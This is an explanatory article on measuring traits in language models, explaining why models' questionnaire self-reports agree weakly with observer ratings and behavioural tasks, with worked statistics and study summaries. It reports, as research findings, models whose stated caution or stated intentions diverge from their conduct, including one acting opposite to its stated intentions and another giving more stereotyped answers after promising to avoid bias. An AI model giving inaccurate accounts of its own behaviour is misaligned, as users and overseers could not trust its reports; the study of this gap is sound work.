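# Interpreting weak cross-method trait agreement in language models

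## What does it mean for two measures of the same trait to disagree?

In personality psychology, a trait is a lasting tendency that shows in many situations and varies between people. A cautious person, for example, tends to reread a contract before signing it, keep some savings in the bank and slow down on a wet road. Psychologists cannot observe caution itself, so they infer it from something they can observe and express the result as a number, the trait score. They may ask people to describe themselves, ask acquaintances to describe them, or record what they do in a set task. Each of these ways of obtaining a trait score is called a method.

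Researchers now apply these methods to large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, with the models as respondents. A trait here is a lasting tendency on which models differ. Questionnaires would be a useful way to predict a model's behavior, because giving one takes far less work than thoroughly recording what the model does. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who wants to predict how a financial advice model will act from its stated attitude to risk. Such predictions only work if different methods give similar scores for the same trait. In language models they often do not, and researchers disagree about why.

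### Four ways to score a model's caution

The most common method is self-report, in which a model answers questions about its own tendencies, usually on a numbered agreement scale. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote a questionnaire about the habits of chat assistants and gave it to 25 models from 17 developers. One of its five scales, Guardedness, covers one kind of caution, the tendency to refuse ambiguous requests and signal safety concerns. The model is first told to read a statement and reply with only a number, and that no answer is correct or incorrect. It then rates how well a statement such as "I decline requests that others might consider acceptable" describes its typical behaviour, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

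Contreras presented every statement in a fresh conversation, thirty times per model, and averaged the answers. Some statements were reverse-keyed, meaning that agreement indicates less of the trait; one was about engaging with sensitive topics when the user has a legitimate reason. Contreras subtracted the answers to reverse-keyed statements from 6, so a 2 became a 4. A model's Guardedness score is the average over the scale's sixteen statements.

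An observer rating is a trait score that humans or other models give after reading a model's replies. Contreras wrote twenty everyday user messages that invited the relevant behaviours without requiring them, and collected five replies to each from every model, 2,500 in all. 151 paid volunteers rated 300 of those replies by marking how far they agreed with one statement per trait. Three LLMs rated the full set, except that each skipped replies from its own developer's models. A model's observer score is the average of these ratings.

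A behavioural task does not rely on descriptions. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured risk-taking in eleven models with the Columbia Card Task, in which a player turns over cards one at a time. Most cards add points, a few take many points away, and the player may stop at any time. The risk-taking score is essentially the number of cards turned over, so a player who stops early is scored as cautious.

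Text measures are also counts, but of words. A short program can count disclaimers or typical refusal phrases in a model's replies. The count doesn't depend on a rater's opinion, but it may not measure what its name suggests. When Contreras counted refusal phrases, the models that used more of them tended to get lower caution ratings from human readers. The word list had apparently matched polite deflections, and Contreras declined to interpret the measure.

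All four numbers can be labeled "caution", but the card game is about losing points and the Guardedness scale is about awkward requests. The idea that a model that stops early in the card game will also hesitate over an ambiguous medical question is a claim about the trait that researchers can test. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) tests whether six models keep the same rank order of risk attitude across three tasks. A stable order counts as evidence for a general trait, while an order that changes from task to task would suggest separate habits.

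### Why a questionnaire answer is also a text completion

A language model takes a text and computes the probability that each word or word fragment in its vocabulary comes next. The software around the model samples one of them, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the reply is complete. Training repeatedly adjusts the model on an enormous collection of human writing so that it gives a higher probability to the word that actually came next. The resulting model can continue almost any text in almost any voice, such as a surgeon's or a nervous teenager's. In post-training, developers train it further on examples of good replies and on judgements of its own replies, which turns it into an assistant with a fairly steady manner.

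A language model receives a questionnaire item as text that stops where the answer digit belongs, and it computes a probability for each digit. Suppose the probabilities are 5, 10, 20, 45 and 20 per cent for the answers 1 to 5. Repeated draws will average about 3.65, the sum of each digit times its probability. Contreras checked this on seven models whose probabilities users can see, and the average of thirty draws matched the calculated value almost perfectly.

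When a model rates a statement about itself, the digit it gives is a likely continuation of the text. The model can produce that digit without consulting its past behavior, and a fresh conversation contains no record of that behavior. A 4 may be likely because people tend to answer such items with a 4, because post-training has taught the assistant to describe itself as careful, or because of something that also shapes what the model does elsewhere. A refusal and a decision to stop turning cards are text completions too, so a self-report is not false merely because it is one. Its accuracy depends on whether the influences that make a high number likely after a statement about caution also make cautious replies likely in other conversations.

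### Correlations, and who the respondents are

Convergence is the correlation between the scores that different methods give for the same trait. A correlation, written *r*, runs from −1 to 1. It equals 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall in exact proportion, and it is near 0 when they have no linear relationship. It ignores the overall level of the scores, so if every model rated itself exactly one point more cautious than observers did, *r* would still be 1. Low convergence means that two methods place the respondents differently relative to one another. In Contreras's data, Llama 4 Maverick, a model from Meta, described itself as slightly less guarded than the average of the 25 models, while human raters put it almost two standard deviations above the average. One such case proves little, but there are many of them when convergence is low.

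The respondents in such a comparison are usually different models. Kocielnik and colleagues instead computed a separate correlation within each model. They obtained about 54 observations per model by varying the temperature (which controls how random the sampling is), the random seed and the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation). Such a correlation shows whether a model's words and conduct shift together, for example whether it reports more caution under the settings in which it acts more cautiously. This could be true of every model even if the models that report the most caution overall are not the ones that act most cautiously. Comparisons between models bear more directly on traits, since a trait is something on which respondents differ.

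Several of the language models in a sample usually come from the same developer and share training data and methods, so a sample of 25 models provides less independent information than 25 people picked at random.

### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

A single correlation between two measures of caution is hard to interpret, because a researcher cannot tell how much of it comes from caution. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, set out what became the standard approach to this problem. The two American psychologists started from the observation that every test joins some trait content to a procedure that has nothing in particular to do with that trait. A questionnaire on caution registers caution, and it also registers whatever else makes a respondent fill in questionnaires in a certain way. Differences in scores that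 come from the method and not from the trait are method variance. To detect them, a researcher has to measure at least two traits by at least two methods and lay out all the correlations in one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. It holds four kinds of correlation:

- same trait, same method: the reliability of each measure, which Campbell and Fiske put in parentheses along the diagonal;
- same trait, different methods: the convergence, or in their vocabulary the validity values;
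- different traits, same method;
- different traits, different methods.

The matrix below uses invented data for 25 models, each scored by self-report and by observers on caution and verbosity (the tendency to say more than the user asked for).

| | Caution, self-report | Verbosity, self-report | Caution, observers | Verbosity, observers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caution, self-report | (.90) | | | |
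| Verbosity, self-report | .50 | (.90) | | |
| Caution, observers | .20 | .15 | (.60) | |
| Verbosity, observers | .10 | .45 | .30 | (.50) |

Campbell and Fiske's criterion for convergent validity is that the correlation between two methods' measures of the same trait should differ significantly from zero and be large enough to encourage further work. The correlation for verbosity (.45) meets this criterion, but the one for caution (.20) does not, since with 25 respondents chance alone often produces a correlation of that size.

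Their other criteria concern discriminant validity, the requirement that measures of different traits remain distinguishable. First, measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate more highly than measures of different traits by different methods. Verbosity meets this criterion comfortably (.45 against .15 and .10) and caution only just does (.20 against the same two values). The second criterion is more demanding: the same-trait correlation should also exceed the correlations between different traits measured by the same method. Caution and verbosity correlate at .50 in self-reports and .30 in observer ratings. Caution's .20 is below both values, while verbosity's .45 exceeds only the .30. Third, the correlations between traits should follow the same pattern whichever methods supply the scores. Two traits have only one correlation between them, so there is no pattern to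 compare, which is one reason to include a third trait.

In the table, self-reported caution and self-reported verbosity correlate at .50, but the correlation falls to .15 or .10 when observers supply one of the two scores. Most of the .50 therefore looks like method variance, meaning that something about how models answer questionnaires affects both self-report scores, regardless of how the models behave in conversation. A reader who saw only the .50 might instead conclude that cautious models are wordy.

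Campbell and Fiske found method variance of this kind in most of the published data they re-examined. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, peer ratings of courtesy correlated .74 with peer ratings of honesty but only .13 with courtesy scores from a word-association test. The same reasoning applies to AI benchmarks. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compared the rankings of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. In some cases, benchmarks that shared a design feature, such as scoring format, agreed more closely than benchmarks for the same concept.

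The criteria have known limits. In *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) object that raw correlations mix measurement error with genuine disagreement, and that the 1959 guidelines include no formal significance tests. They also object to treating "method" as mere contamination, since what varies between raters, occasions or settings may be as real as the trait. Campbell and Fiske had already conceded that a habit of agreeing with every statement, which is a nuisance when measuring caution, is the trait of interest to someone who studies agreement.

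### Reliability and the correction for attenuation

Reliability is the share of the variance in a score that is repeatable. If the observers' caution ratings have a reliability of .60, then 60 per cent of the variance between models would recur in a repeat of the same procedure. The other 40 per cent comes from chance, such as which replies a rater happened to read. Researchers estimate reliability by measuring twice in nearly the same way. They may run a questionnaire again, or randomly split each model's ratings into two halves and correlate the halves, adjusting for the smaller number of ratings in each.

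Campbell and Fiske placed reliability and validity on one continuum, defining reliability as agreement between measurements by methods as similar as possible and validity as agreement between measurements by methods as different as possible. A score can therefore be highly reliable and still fail to measure the intended trait. If each model had a fixed tendency to agree with statements regardless of content, a questionnaire would give nearly the same scores every time, but it would be measuring that tendency. This distinction matters for language models because their self-reports are highly repeatable. In Contreras's study, the scores from the first fifteen runs correlated at least .965 with those from the last fifteen, while the human ratings had reliabilities between .31 and .62.

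Noise pulls a correlation towards zero, because the accidental parts of two scores have nothing in common. The effect is known as attenuation, and the psychologist Charles Spearman published a correction for it in 1904:

r_true = r_observed / sqrt(r_xx * r_yy)

Here r_observed is the correlation the researcher found, r_xx and r_yy are the reliabilities of the two measures, and r_true is the estimated correlation between noise-free scores. For caution in the invented matrix, the observed correlation is .20 and the reliabilities are .90 and .60. The product of the reliabilities is .54 and its square root is about .73, so r_true is .20 divided by .73, or about .27. Even if self-report and observers measured exactly the same thing, scores this noisy would correlate no higher than about .73 on average.

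Because the correction is a division, it raises a moderate correlation far more than a tiny one. It raised Contreras's correlation for verbosity from .40 to .71 and left the correlation for Guardedness close to zero. It assumes that the noise in one measure is unrelated to the noise in the other and that the reliabilities are right, since a reliability estimate that is too low inflates the result. The correction does not remove method variance, which repeats from one run to the next and so counts as part of the reliable score.

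### Three readings of low convergence

A correlation that stays low after the correction still needs an explanation. Campbell and Fiske considered this common and listed the possibilities: both methods may be inadequate for the trait, one may measure something else, or the trait may not be a unity, so that responses depend on the incidental features of each test. Kocielnik and colleagues point out that earlier studies of LLMs established a gap between self-report and behaviour without settling whether it comes from the instrument, the context of the questioning or the models themselves. They designed their experiments to address that question. Desai and colleagues describe the same ambiguity in benchmarks, where two tests of "reasoning" may correlate weakly because one is invalid or because each captures a different but legitimate idea of reasoning.

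For language models the possibilities come down to three readings:

- Models have no stable traits, and their self-reports describe a simulated respondent, the imagined author of questionnaire answers whom a model's text portrays.
- Models may well have stable traits, but the instruments are badly adapted to them, so that the scores reflect such things as response bias, a tendency to favour one end of a scale whatever the item says.
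- Each method brings out a different but real persona, a coherent character that a model enacts in a given context and that also governs its conduct in similar settings.

A simulated respondent and a method-specific persona can give identical questionnaire answers. The simulated respondent exists only in those answers, but a persona that self-report brings out should also show in the model's behavior in other settings that resemble a survey.

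The simulated-respondent reading makes two claims, either of which could be true without the other: that models have no traits, and that their self-reports are not about the model. A model might consistently refuse ambiguous requests, stop early in card games and hedge its medical advice, yet describe somebody bold in its questionnaire answers. It would then have a trait, but its self-report would be about someone else. Human raters and LLM judges in Contreras's study largely agreed on which models were guarded, which is some evidence against the claim about traits but not against the claim about self-reports. The evidence is modest, because both groups judged replies to the same twenty messages and a trait has to show in many situations. Conversely, a model whose caution changed with every change of wording would have no trait of caution to report, but if it answered that its behaviour depends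 on the wording, its self-report would be accurate.

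## How weak is the agreement in models, and how weak is it in people?

People's descriptions of themselves correlate only modestly with their behavior, so a modest correlation in language models would be unremarkable. But the studies of models compare different kinds of measures, so each needs to be judged against human studies that compare the same kinds. Psychologists usually find fair agreement between a person's questionnaire answers and ratings by people who know them, but much less between questionnaire answers and results on laboratory tasks.

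### A questionnaire written for chat assistants

Most earlier studies gave models questionnaires written for people. When the answers failed to match behaviour, either the self-descriptions or the vocabulary could be at fault. A word such as "talkative", for example, may not capture any way in which chat assistants differ. Contreras tried to rule out the vocabulary as the cause by writing 300 items about things assistants do, such as agreeing with a mistaken user, refusing harmless requests and adding unrequested detail. The scales are built from the 240 items that are statements a model rates from 1 to 5.

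Contreras sorted the statements using factor analysis, which groups items whose scores rise and fall together, rather than deciding the groups in advance. This produced five groups, and Contreras dropped every statement that fitted none of them or more than one, leaving 100. The first fifteen runs and the last fifteen gave almost the same groups, and at least 90 of the 100 statements stayed in the same group when any one developer's models were left out. The models' self-descriptions therefore have a repeatable structure. However, the five-factor model fits the answers poorly by the usual statistical tests, and Contreras does not claim that a different set of models would produce the same five scales.

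The table gives the correlations across the 25 models. The last column applies Spearman's correction for noise to the first column of figures.

| Scale | A high score means that the model | Self-report and humans | Self-report and LLM judges | Humans and LLM judges | Self-report and humans, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | adapts to the user, structures its replies, engages | .18 | .53 | .59 | .26 |
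| Deference | stays within the request, withholds judgement | −.10 | .14 | .25 | −.18 |
| Guardedness | refuses ambiguous requests, acts cautiously | −.14 | −.11 | .63 | −.18 |
| Boldness | is original, confident and opinionated | .10 | −.11 | .55 | .14 |
| Verbosity | adds disclaimers, preambles and offers | .40 | .20 | .53 | .71 |
| Mean | | .09 | .13 | .51 | |

The mean correlation between self-report and human ratings is .09. Its 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from −.07 to .18, which rules out moderate agreement on average. The intervals for the single scales are much wider and all include zero, so they give only a rough estimate of the agreement on any one scale.

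Human raters and LLM judges agreed far better, at .51 on average. This is evidence against blaming the .09 on careless raters or on replies too similar to tell apart. Single ratings were noisy, and volunteers who read the same reply often disagreed, most of all about Responsiveness and Deference. But each model's human score is an average of many ratings (median 37), which cancels enough of the noise for the human scores to agree with the judges' scores. The .51 probably overstates the agreement a little, because both groups rated the same five statements and so shared part of their method.

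Contreras also compared the self-reports with features that a program can count without raters. Models that described themselves as more responsive, a scale that includes giving structured answers, used headings, bullet points and similar formatting about as much as the others (.09). They used somewhat fewer exclamation marks (−.41), although the interval for this estimate just includes zero.

Earlier versions of the paper contain different numbers because Contreras calculated some scale scores without reversing the statements that run against the rest of their scale. For Guardedness, the faulty score correlated −.42 with the correct one. The earlier analysis showed a positive correlation for Guardedness, but the corrected one does not. The main finding, that agreement is weak except for Verbosity, still holds after the correction.

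### Verbosity and guardedness

The .40 for Verbosity is uncertain on its own (interval −.18 to .70), but a second analysis supports it. Contreras correlated self-reports with human ratings separately for each of the twenty messages. For Verbosity, the correlation averaged .22 and was positive on thirteen of the twenty, a result unlikely to occur by chance (p = .008). No other scale showed a reliable positive correlation in this analysis.

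Self-reported Verbosity correlates only .12 with the number of words in a model's replies and .35 with the number of times it offers to do something more, so it is not simply a measure of how much the model writes. This fits the scale's content, which covers unrequested additions such as warnings and closing offers. A model whose users ask for long answers can write them without adding any of these.

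Caution should have been an easier case, because human raters scored Guardedness more repeatably than any other scale, with a reliability of .62, and agreed with the judges at .63. Agreement was .78 on the 300 replies that both groups rated, though Contreras had chosen those replies to cover a wide range of judge scores, which tends to raise a correlation. The models' descriptions of themselves still did not match the differences that observers saw. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as almost two standard deviations less guarded than average, while human raters put it slightly above average.

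Contreras suggests that post-training attaches more value to caution than to brevity, so that models describe themselves as careful regardless of how they behave. This explanation fits the Opus result poorly, because Opus did not describe itself as careful. The models also differed considerably in how cautious they claimed to be, with average Guardedness scores ranging from 2.77 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 4.67 for Gemini 3.1 Flash. These differences did not match the ratings.

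One smaller result does suggest some agreement. On the four messages meant to bring out caution, self-reported Guardedness correlated .35 with human ratings. Contreras treats this as a hypothesis, because each model had only six to nine ratings on those messages and the result was not significant after correcting for tests of all five scales. It is worth testing with more messages of this kind, since most of the other sixteen gave a model little reason to be cautious and may have diluted a real relationship.

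### Model judges agree with self-reports where people do not

On Responsiveness, self-reports correlate .53 with the ratings of LLM judges but only .18 with those of human raters. Some of this difference is noise, since the human raters rated far fewer replies than the judges. Correcting the human figure for noise raises it to .26, still half the judges' uncorrected figure. A direct test of the difference between .53 and .18 gives p = .04, which would not be significant after correcting for tests on all five scales.

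Contreras also examined whether a single shared quality could explain all three correlations. Suppose that self-reports, judges' ratings and human ratings each reflect the same underlying responsiveness, plus noise of their own, and that they correlate with it at a, b and c. The three correlations would then be:

r_self,judge = a × b

r_judge,human = b × c

r_self,human = a × c

The product of the first two correlations is a × b² × c, which cannot exceed a × c because b² cannot exceed 1. The correlation between self-report and human ratings should therefore be at least as large as the product of the other two, about .32, but the observed value is .18. This suggests that self-reports and judges share something that human raters do not, though with 25 models the shortfall could be chance.

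If a second factor contributes to the correlation between self-reports and LLM judges, it does not appear to be length, formatting or exclamation marks, because the correlation rose to .67 when Contreras held these constant. Style was a plausible explanation because LLM judges are known to favour long and heavily formatted text, and models that write such text might also describe themselves as responsive. Contreras guesses that training has given both the models under study and the judging models a similar standard of how a helpful assistant sounds. Whatever the cause, a developer who checked this scale only against LLM judges would have concluded that the self-reports were fairly accurate.

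### Human questionnaires and laboratory tasks

*The Personality Illusion*, a 2025 study by Han and colleagues, compared models' self-reports with their decisions rather than with ratings. The version later published at ICML, a machine-learning conference, covers 18 models. The models answered questionnaires on the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and on self-regulation, the ability to control one's impulses. They then did tasks adapted from psychology that measured risk-taking, stereotyping, honesty about their own knowledge and sycophancy, the tendency to give way to a user's opinion. Research on people suggests which way many of these traits and behaviors should be related. For example, people with more self-regulation tend to take fewer risks.

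About 24 per cent of the associations between a trait and a task were statistically significant, compared with the 5 per cent or so that chance alone would produce at the usual threshold. Self-reports and task behaviour may therefore have some connection in these models. But only about 52 per cent of the significant associations ran in the direction found in people, which is close to chance. A reader who interpreted a model's trait scores like a person's would get the direction of these associations wrong about half the time.

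Han and colleagues then tried to change the self-reports and the behaviour together through persona injection, which means instructing a model to take on a character. One set of prompts described an agreeable character, and they checked whether it raised both self-reported agreeableness and sycophantic behaviour. Another described a self-regulated character, which should have raised self-reported self-regulation and reduced risk-taking. They wrote each persona in three ways, following earlier research.

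To compare the effects, the researchers calculated how well each score predicted whether the model had been given a persona prompt. With the agreeable persona, a rise of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that the prompt was present by roughly 37 to 81, depending on the prompt's wording. The same rise in sycophancy multiplied them by 1.4 at most. Self-reported self-regulation also clearly predicted the self-regulation persona, but risk-taking did not predict it at all. The self-regulation prompts also shifted self-reports of other traits. They raised conscientiousness even more than self-regulation, and they lowered agreeableness and openness.

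This experiment shows that a prompt can change a model's questionnaire answers and leave its decisions almost unchanged. It is weaker evidence about whether the persona affected behaviour in general. A model that has just read that it is kind and cooperative needs only to repeat this when a questionnaire asks about kindness. Sycophancy is less directly related to that description, since an agreeable person can still tell a friend that they are wrong.

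The same group (Kocielnik and colleagues) later ran a different analysis with newer models, correlating Big Five scores with task behaviour separately within each model. They gave the questionnaire and the task in the same conversation, so that the model could use its earlier answers. Only 3 of the 88 correlations were significant, when chance would produce about four, and only one of the three was in the expected direction. Statements about the task itself, such as an intention to turn cards carefully in the coming game, predicted behaviour much better, with an average correlation of .25 across four tasks.

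### Questionnaire profiles and likely replies

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, studied situations closer than card games to ordinary use of a chat assistant. They tested eight open models with 4 billion to 235 billion parameters. The models' weights are public, so researchers can calculate how probable a given reply is.

Song and colleagues used 104 real queries from chat logs and advice columns, each with five possible replies. In earlier work, 681 people had filled in questionnaires on the Big Five and on ten basic values, such as benevolence, power and hedonism, and had rated how closely the replies matched their own thinking. A reply received the label "benevolence", for instance, if people with high benevolence scores tended to identify with it. Song's team then calculated the log-probability of every reply under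 each model and averaged it over the replies with the same label. This gave each model one ranking of the ten values and another of the five traits, which the team compared with the rankings from the model's own questionnaire answers.

This comparison differs from Contreras's. A high correlation here means that both methods put a given model's values in the same order, but the methods could still rank two models differently on benevolence. The results are therefore separate evidence from the .09, not another estimate of the same quantity.

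The agreement was again low. For values, the ranking from reply probabilities correlated on average .31 with one questionnaire and .28 with a shorter one. For the Big Five, the average correlations were .26 and .11. Individual models varied widely. On the Big Five, the larger Qwen 2.5 model reached .70 and .90, while the larger Gemma 3 model had correlations of −.50 and −.80. With only five traits to rank, swapping two of them can change the correlation substantially, so the averages are more informative than the extremes. In all eight models, hedonism ranked lower and power ranked higher by reply probability than by questionnaire, but most other differences varied from model to model, so there was no common pattern that a researcher could correct for.

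Song and colleagues also investigated why models answer questionnaires so consistently. A model that agrees with one statement about being organised will usually agree with the next, which researchers have often taken as a sign of a stable disposition. This consistency disappeared in the reply probabilities, where replies with the same label were no longer similarly probable. The team found that models could recognise which trait a questionnaire item was about from its wording, whereas the everyday queries gave far weaker clues. When the team rewrote the items to make the trait less obvious, the answers became less consistent. Some of the apparent stability therefore seems to come from models recognising that several questions are about the same trait.

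The study also tested prompts that assigned the model a demographic identity. These prompts shifted the questionnaire answers in ways that resembled real differences between groups of people, but produced no such shift in the reply probabilities. *The Personality Illusion* had found much the same split between words and decisions with persona injection.

The prepared replies came from elsewhere, so they may be nothing like what these models would write. Song and colleagues checked this by drawing ten replies from each model per query and ranking them together with the five prepared ones. The most probable prepared reply had a median rank of fourth out of fifteen, so at least some of the prepared replies were plausible. A value questionnaire and a set of replies might also have little to do with each other even in people, so the researchers tested participants whose data they had not used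 to label the replies. These participants identified more with replies that matched their questionnaire profiles. But they were judging how similar a reply was to their own thinking, which is itself a kind of self-report. The test for models was harder because their second score depended on what they were likely to write.

### Why two questionnaires agree so well

Some studies report much higher correlations. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2025) gave 18 models two standard Big Five questionnaires, the IPIP-NEO and the BFI. For the largest instruction-trained models, they report correlations of about .80 to .90 between the two questionnaires' scores for the same trait. They describe this as convergent validity, and it does show that a model's answers are not tied to the exact wording of one test.

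Agreement between two questionnaires is not agreement across methods in Campbell and Fiske's sense, because both scores are self-reports. If a model's answers describe an imaginary tidy and sociable person, both questionnaires will yield high scores for tidiness and sociability. On the continuum from reliability to validity, their agreement is close to the reliability end.

Song and colleagues found both high and low agreement in the same eight models. Rankings correlated .74 between two value questionnaires and .77 between two Big Five questionnaires, but only .11 to .31 when reply probabilities replaced one of the questionnaires. The .77 may overstate the agreement, because the ten-item BFI is a short version of the 44-item BFI, and a model that takes both will answer nearly the same questions twice.

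Serapio-García and colleagues found that prompts describing a personality changed both a model's questionnaire answers and the text it wrote, in the expected direction. Their study gave models different tasks from those in *The Personality Illusion*, whose persona results seem to contradict this finding. A model told to be outgoing can easily write an outgoing message, because the instruction applies directly to the style of the text, but it is much less clear how an outgoing character should play a card game. In both studies the prompt supplies the personality, so neither result shows whether a model without such a prompt describes its own habits correctly.

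### What psychologists find in people

The best human comparison for Contreras's study is the agreement between people's self-ratings and other people's ratings of them. *An Other Perspective on Personality* (Connelly and Ones, 2010) combined 263 samples with more than 44,000 people. In this field, self-ratings typically correlate at around .3 to .5 with ratings by family or friends. Connelly and Ones found that seeing someone often makes an observer somewhat more accurate, but that large gains require a close relationship, especially for less visible traits such as emotional stability. Other people's ratings also predicted academic achievement and job performance better than self-ratings did, so human self-reports are far from a gold standard too.

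Agreement with behavioural tasks is much lower. Kocielnik and colleagues cite research in which broad personality traits rarely correlate above about .20 with specific behaviours. *Why Are Self-Report and Behavioral Measures Weakly Correlated?* (Dang, King and Inzlicht, 2020) gives two main reasons. Many behavioural tasks have poor reliability, so a person's score may change considerably from one day to the next. Questionnaires also measure what someone usually does across many situations, while a task records a response to one structured situation at one moment. Someone who drives carefully and reads every contract might still play recklessly in a card game where nothing is at stake.

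More specific questions predict behaviour better. In people, the stated intention to perform a particular action correlates about .47 with performing it, according to the meta-analytic figure that Kocielnik and colleagues use. Asking about an exact behaviour removes part of the mismatch that Dang and colleagues describe.

Agreement also depends on the trait. Vazire (2010), in *Who Knows What About a Person?*, proposed that it matters how observable a trait is and how evaluative it is, meaning how much it matters to a person's self-esteem. People know more than their friends about how anxious they feel, because much of anxiety is invisible. Friends tend to be better judges of a person's intelligence, because most people want to think they are clever. Contreras notes that self-ratings and other people's ratings agree best on traits that are easy to see and carry little praise or blame.

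Verbosity fits this account well because it is visible in the text and fairly neutral. Guardedness fits only in part. Observers could see it well enough to agree about it, so its failure would have to come from evaluation, for example from developers treating caution as a virtue. The part of Vazire's theory about private knowledge is hard to apply to a model, because a model answers each item without any memory of earlier conversations.

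### How far models fall below people

The table sets the human figures beside the nearest results for models.

| Comparison | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report and observers | about .3 to .5 | .09 on average (Contreras) |
| Broad traits and specific tasks | rarely above .20 | .07 at most on three tasks (Kocielnik and colleagues) |
| Specific intentions and the matching task | about .47 | .25, or .40 without the implicit-bias task (Kocielnik and colleagues) |

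The gap between models and people is largest in agreement with observers, where the human figure is at least three times as high. On tasks, agreement is weak in people too, and the models' correlation of .07 is closer to the human .20 than some papers' dramatic titles would suggest. A Big Five questionnaire would also be a poor way to predict how a person plays the card game.

The comparison with observers puts models at a disadvantage in several ways. The human figures come mostly from raters who had known the person for a long time, whereas Contreras's volunteers were strangers to the models they rated, and each model's score rested on between 7 and 19 different replies. Correcting the five correlations for noise raises their average from .09 to about .15, but it cannot make up for what a rater might learn from months of use. Friends may also agree with a person partly because they have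 heard that person talk about themselves, which raises the human correlation without any observation of behaviour. The volunteers had not seen the models' questionnaire answers. Models may also differ less from one another than people do, which would lower every correlation.

Averaging over thirty runs gave the models an advantage by removing nearly all the random variation from their self-reports. Most people fill in a questionnaire only once, perhaps while tired or distracted, yet human self-ratings still show higher agreement.

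The comparison for specific intentions is more favourable to the models, but the .40 omits the implicit-bias task, which uses word associations to detect stereotyping. On that task, models that stated a stronger intention to avoid bias under a given setting then gave more stereotyped answers (−.59). Kocielnik and colleagues argue that psychological theory predicts such a reversal, because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it. That may justify analysing the task separately, but the stated intention would still have misled a user who relied on it.

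Agreement also varies widely between models, which the averages don't show. Across the four tasks, the correlation was .75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku and −.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose behaviour tended to move in the opposite direction from its stated intentions. The models also had their own answers in view while they did the task, whereas a person who says on Monday that they intend to exercise has no transcript of that in front of them on Thursday. When Kocielnik and colleagues put the questions and the task in separate conversations, the agreement collapsed for most models.

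## Could the low correlations be a statistical effect?

Correlations as low as those in Contreras's study can arise even when models have stable traits and describe them fairly accurately. Noisy ratings lower a correlation, and so does a sample of models that hardly differ. A small sample, or one that contains many related models, makes the result imprecise, so the true correlation may be moderate even if the measured one is near zero. Each of these explanations needs checking before a low correlation can count as evidence about what models are like.

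### Noise in the human ratings

The square root in Spearman's correction is also the ceiling, the highest correlation we can expect between two noisy measures. Contreras's self-reports contain almost no noise, so the ceiling depends almost entirely on the human ratings. It ranges from .55 for Deference and Verbosity, the scales with the noisiest ratings, to .78 for Guardedness. The average correlation of .09 is far below all of these values.

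The ceilings may still be too high. Contreras estimated reliability by comparing two halves of the ratings, but both halves came from replies to the same twenty messages. The estimate therefore accounts for noise from disagreement between raters but not from the choice of messages. If the models would have ranked differently on another twenty messages, the ceiling for caution in general is lower than .78, by an unknown amount.

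### Few models, many of them related

With 25 models, a correlation has to reach about .40 to differ significantly from zero. If the true value were exactly .40, about half of all studies of this size would miss it. Contreras calculates that a study would need about 50 models to have an 80 per cent chance of confirming it. A standard approximation gives nearly the same number:

N ≈ 3 + (2.8 / arctanh(r))²

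Here r is the true correlation, and 2.8 is the constant for 80 per cent power at the usual significance threshold. Correlations between broad human traits and specific behaviour rarely exceed .20. For a correlation of that size, the formula gives about 190 models, and few researchers could assemble that many really distinct ones.

Twelve of Contreras's 25 models come from four developers (four from OpenAI, three each from Anthropic and Google, and two from DeepSeek). If models from the same developer were exact copies, the sample would contain only 17 independent respondents, and a correlation would have to reach about .48 to be significant. The effective number of independent respondents is somewhere between 17 and 25.

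Relatedness can also produce a correlation by accident. If OpenAI's four models happen to be wordy and happen to describe themselves as wordy, one coincidence counts four times. Contreras therefore repeated the analysis without each developer in turn, and no conclusion changed. However, Verbosity, the only scale on which self-reports seem to follow human ratings, is also the scale that depends most on a single developer. When Contreras reran the factor analysis without OpenAI's models, the statements' weights on Verbosity matched the original weights at only .61, on an index where .95 counts as equivalence.

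### Range restriction

Range restriction means that the respondents in a sample vary less on a trait than the wider population does. Developers train chat assistants towards similar behavior, so a set of commercial assistants may cover only a narrow part of the possible range of caution.

Suppose that real caution has a standard deviation of 1 point across a varied set of models, and that self-report and observer scores each equal real caution plus an independent error, also with a standard deviation of 1 point. Each score then has a variance of 2, half of it from real caution. The two scores share only real caution, so they correlate at .50.

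Now suppose that training makes the models more alike, and the standard deviation of real caution falls to 0.5. Its variance falls to 0.25, but the errors stay the same, so the scores are as accurate for any single model as they were before. Each score now has a variance of 1.25, and the correlation is 0.25/1.25, or .20. If the standard deviation falls to 0.25, the correlation is only .06.

Spearman's correction can repair this if the errors are random noise, because the reliability of each score then also falls to .20, and the correction gives .20 divided by .20, which is 1. But the correction does not remove method variance, and since Contreras's self-reports are highly repeatable, any error in them must be mostly method variance. Range restriction can therefore explain a correlation that stays low after correction only if the self-reports also contain a good deal of method variance.

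The models were probably not too similar in caution either, because human raters and LLM judges agreed about which ones were guarded. On Deference, by contrast, the human ratings had a reliability of only .31 and agreed weakly with the judges' ratings. The models may differ little on that scale, or readers may not have been able to see the differences.

### Which of the low correlations survive

To account for both noise and sample size, the last column of the table divides the upper end of each confidence interval by the ceiling. This gives a rough upper limit for the correlation between noise-free scores.

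| Scale | Ceiling | 95 per cent interval for self-report and human ratings | Upper end, corrected for noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .68 | −.21 to .46 | .68 |
| Deference | .55 | −.54 to .23 | .42 |
| Guardedness | .78 | −.49 to .16 | .21 |
| Boldness | .70 | −.33 to .47 | .67 |
| Verbosity | .55 | −.18 to .70 | no limit below 1 |

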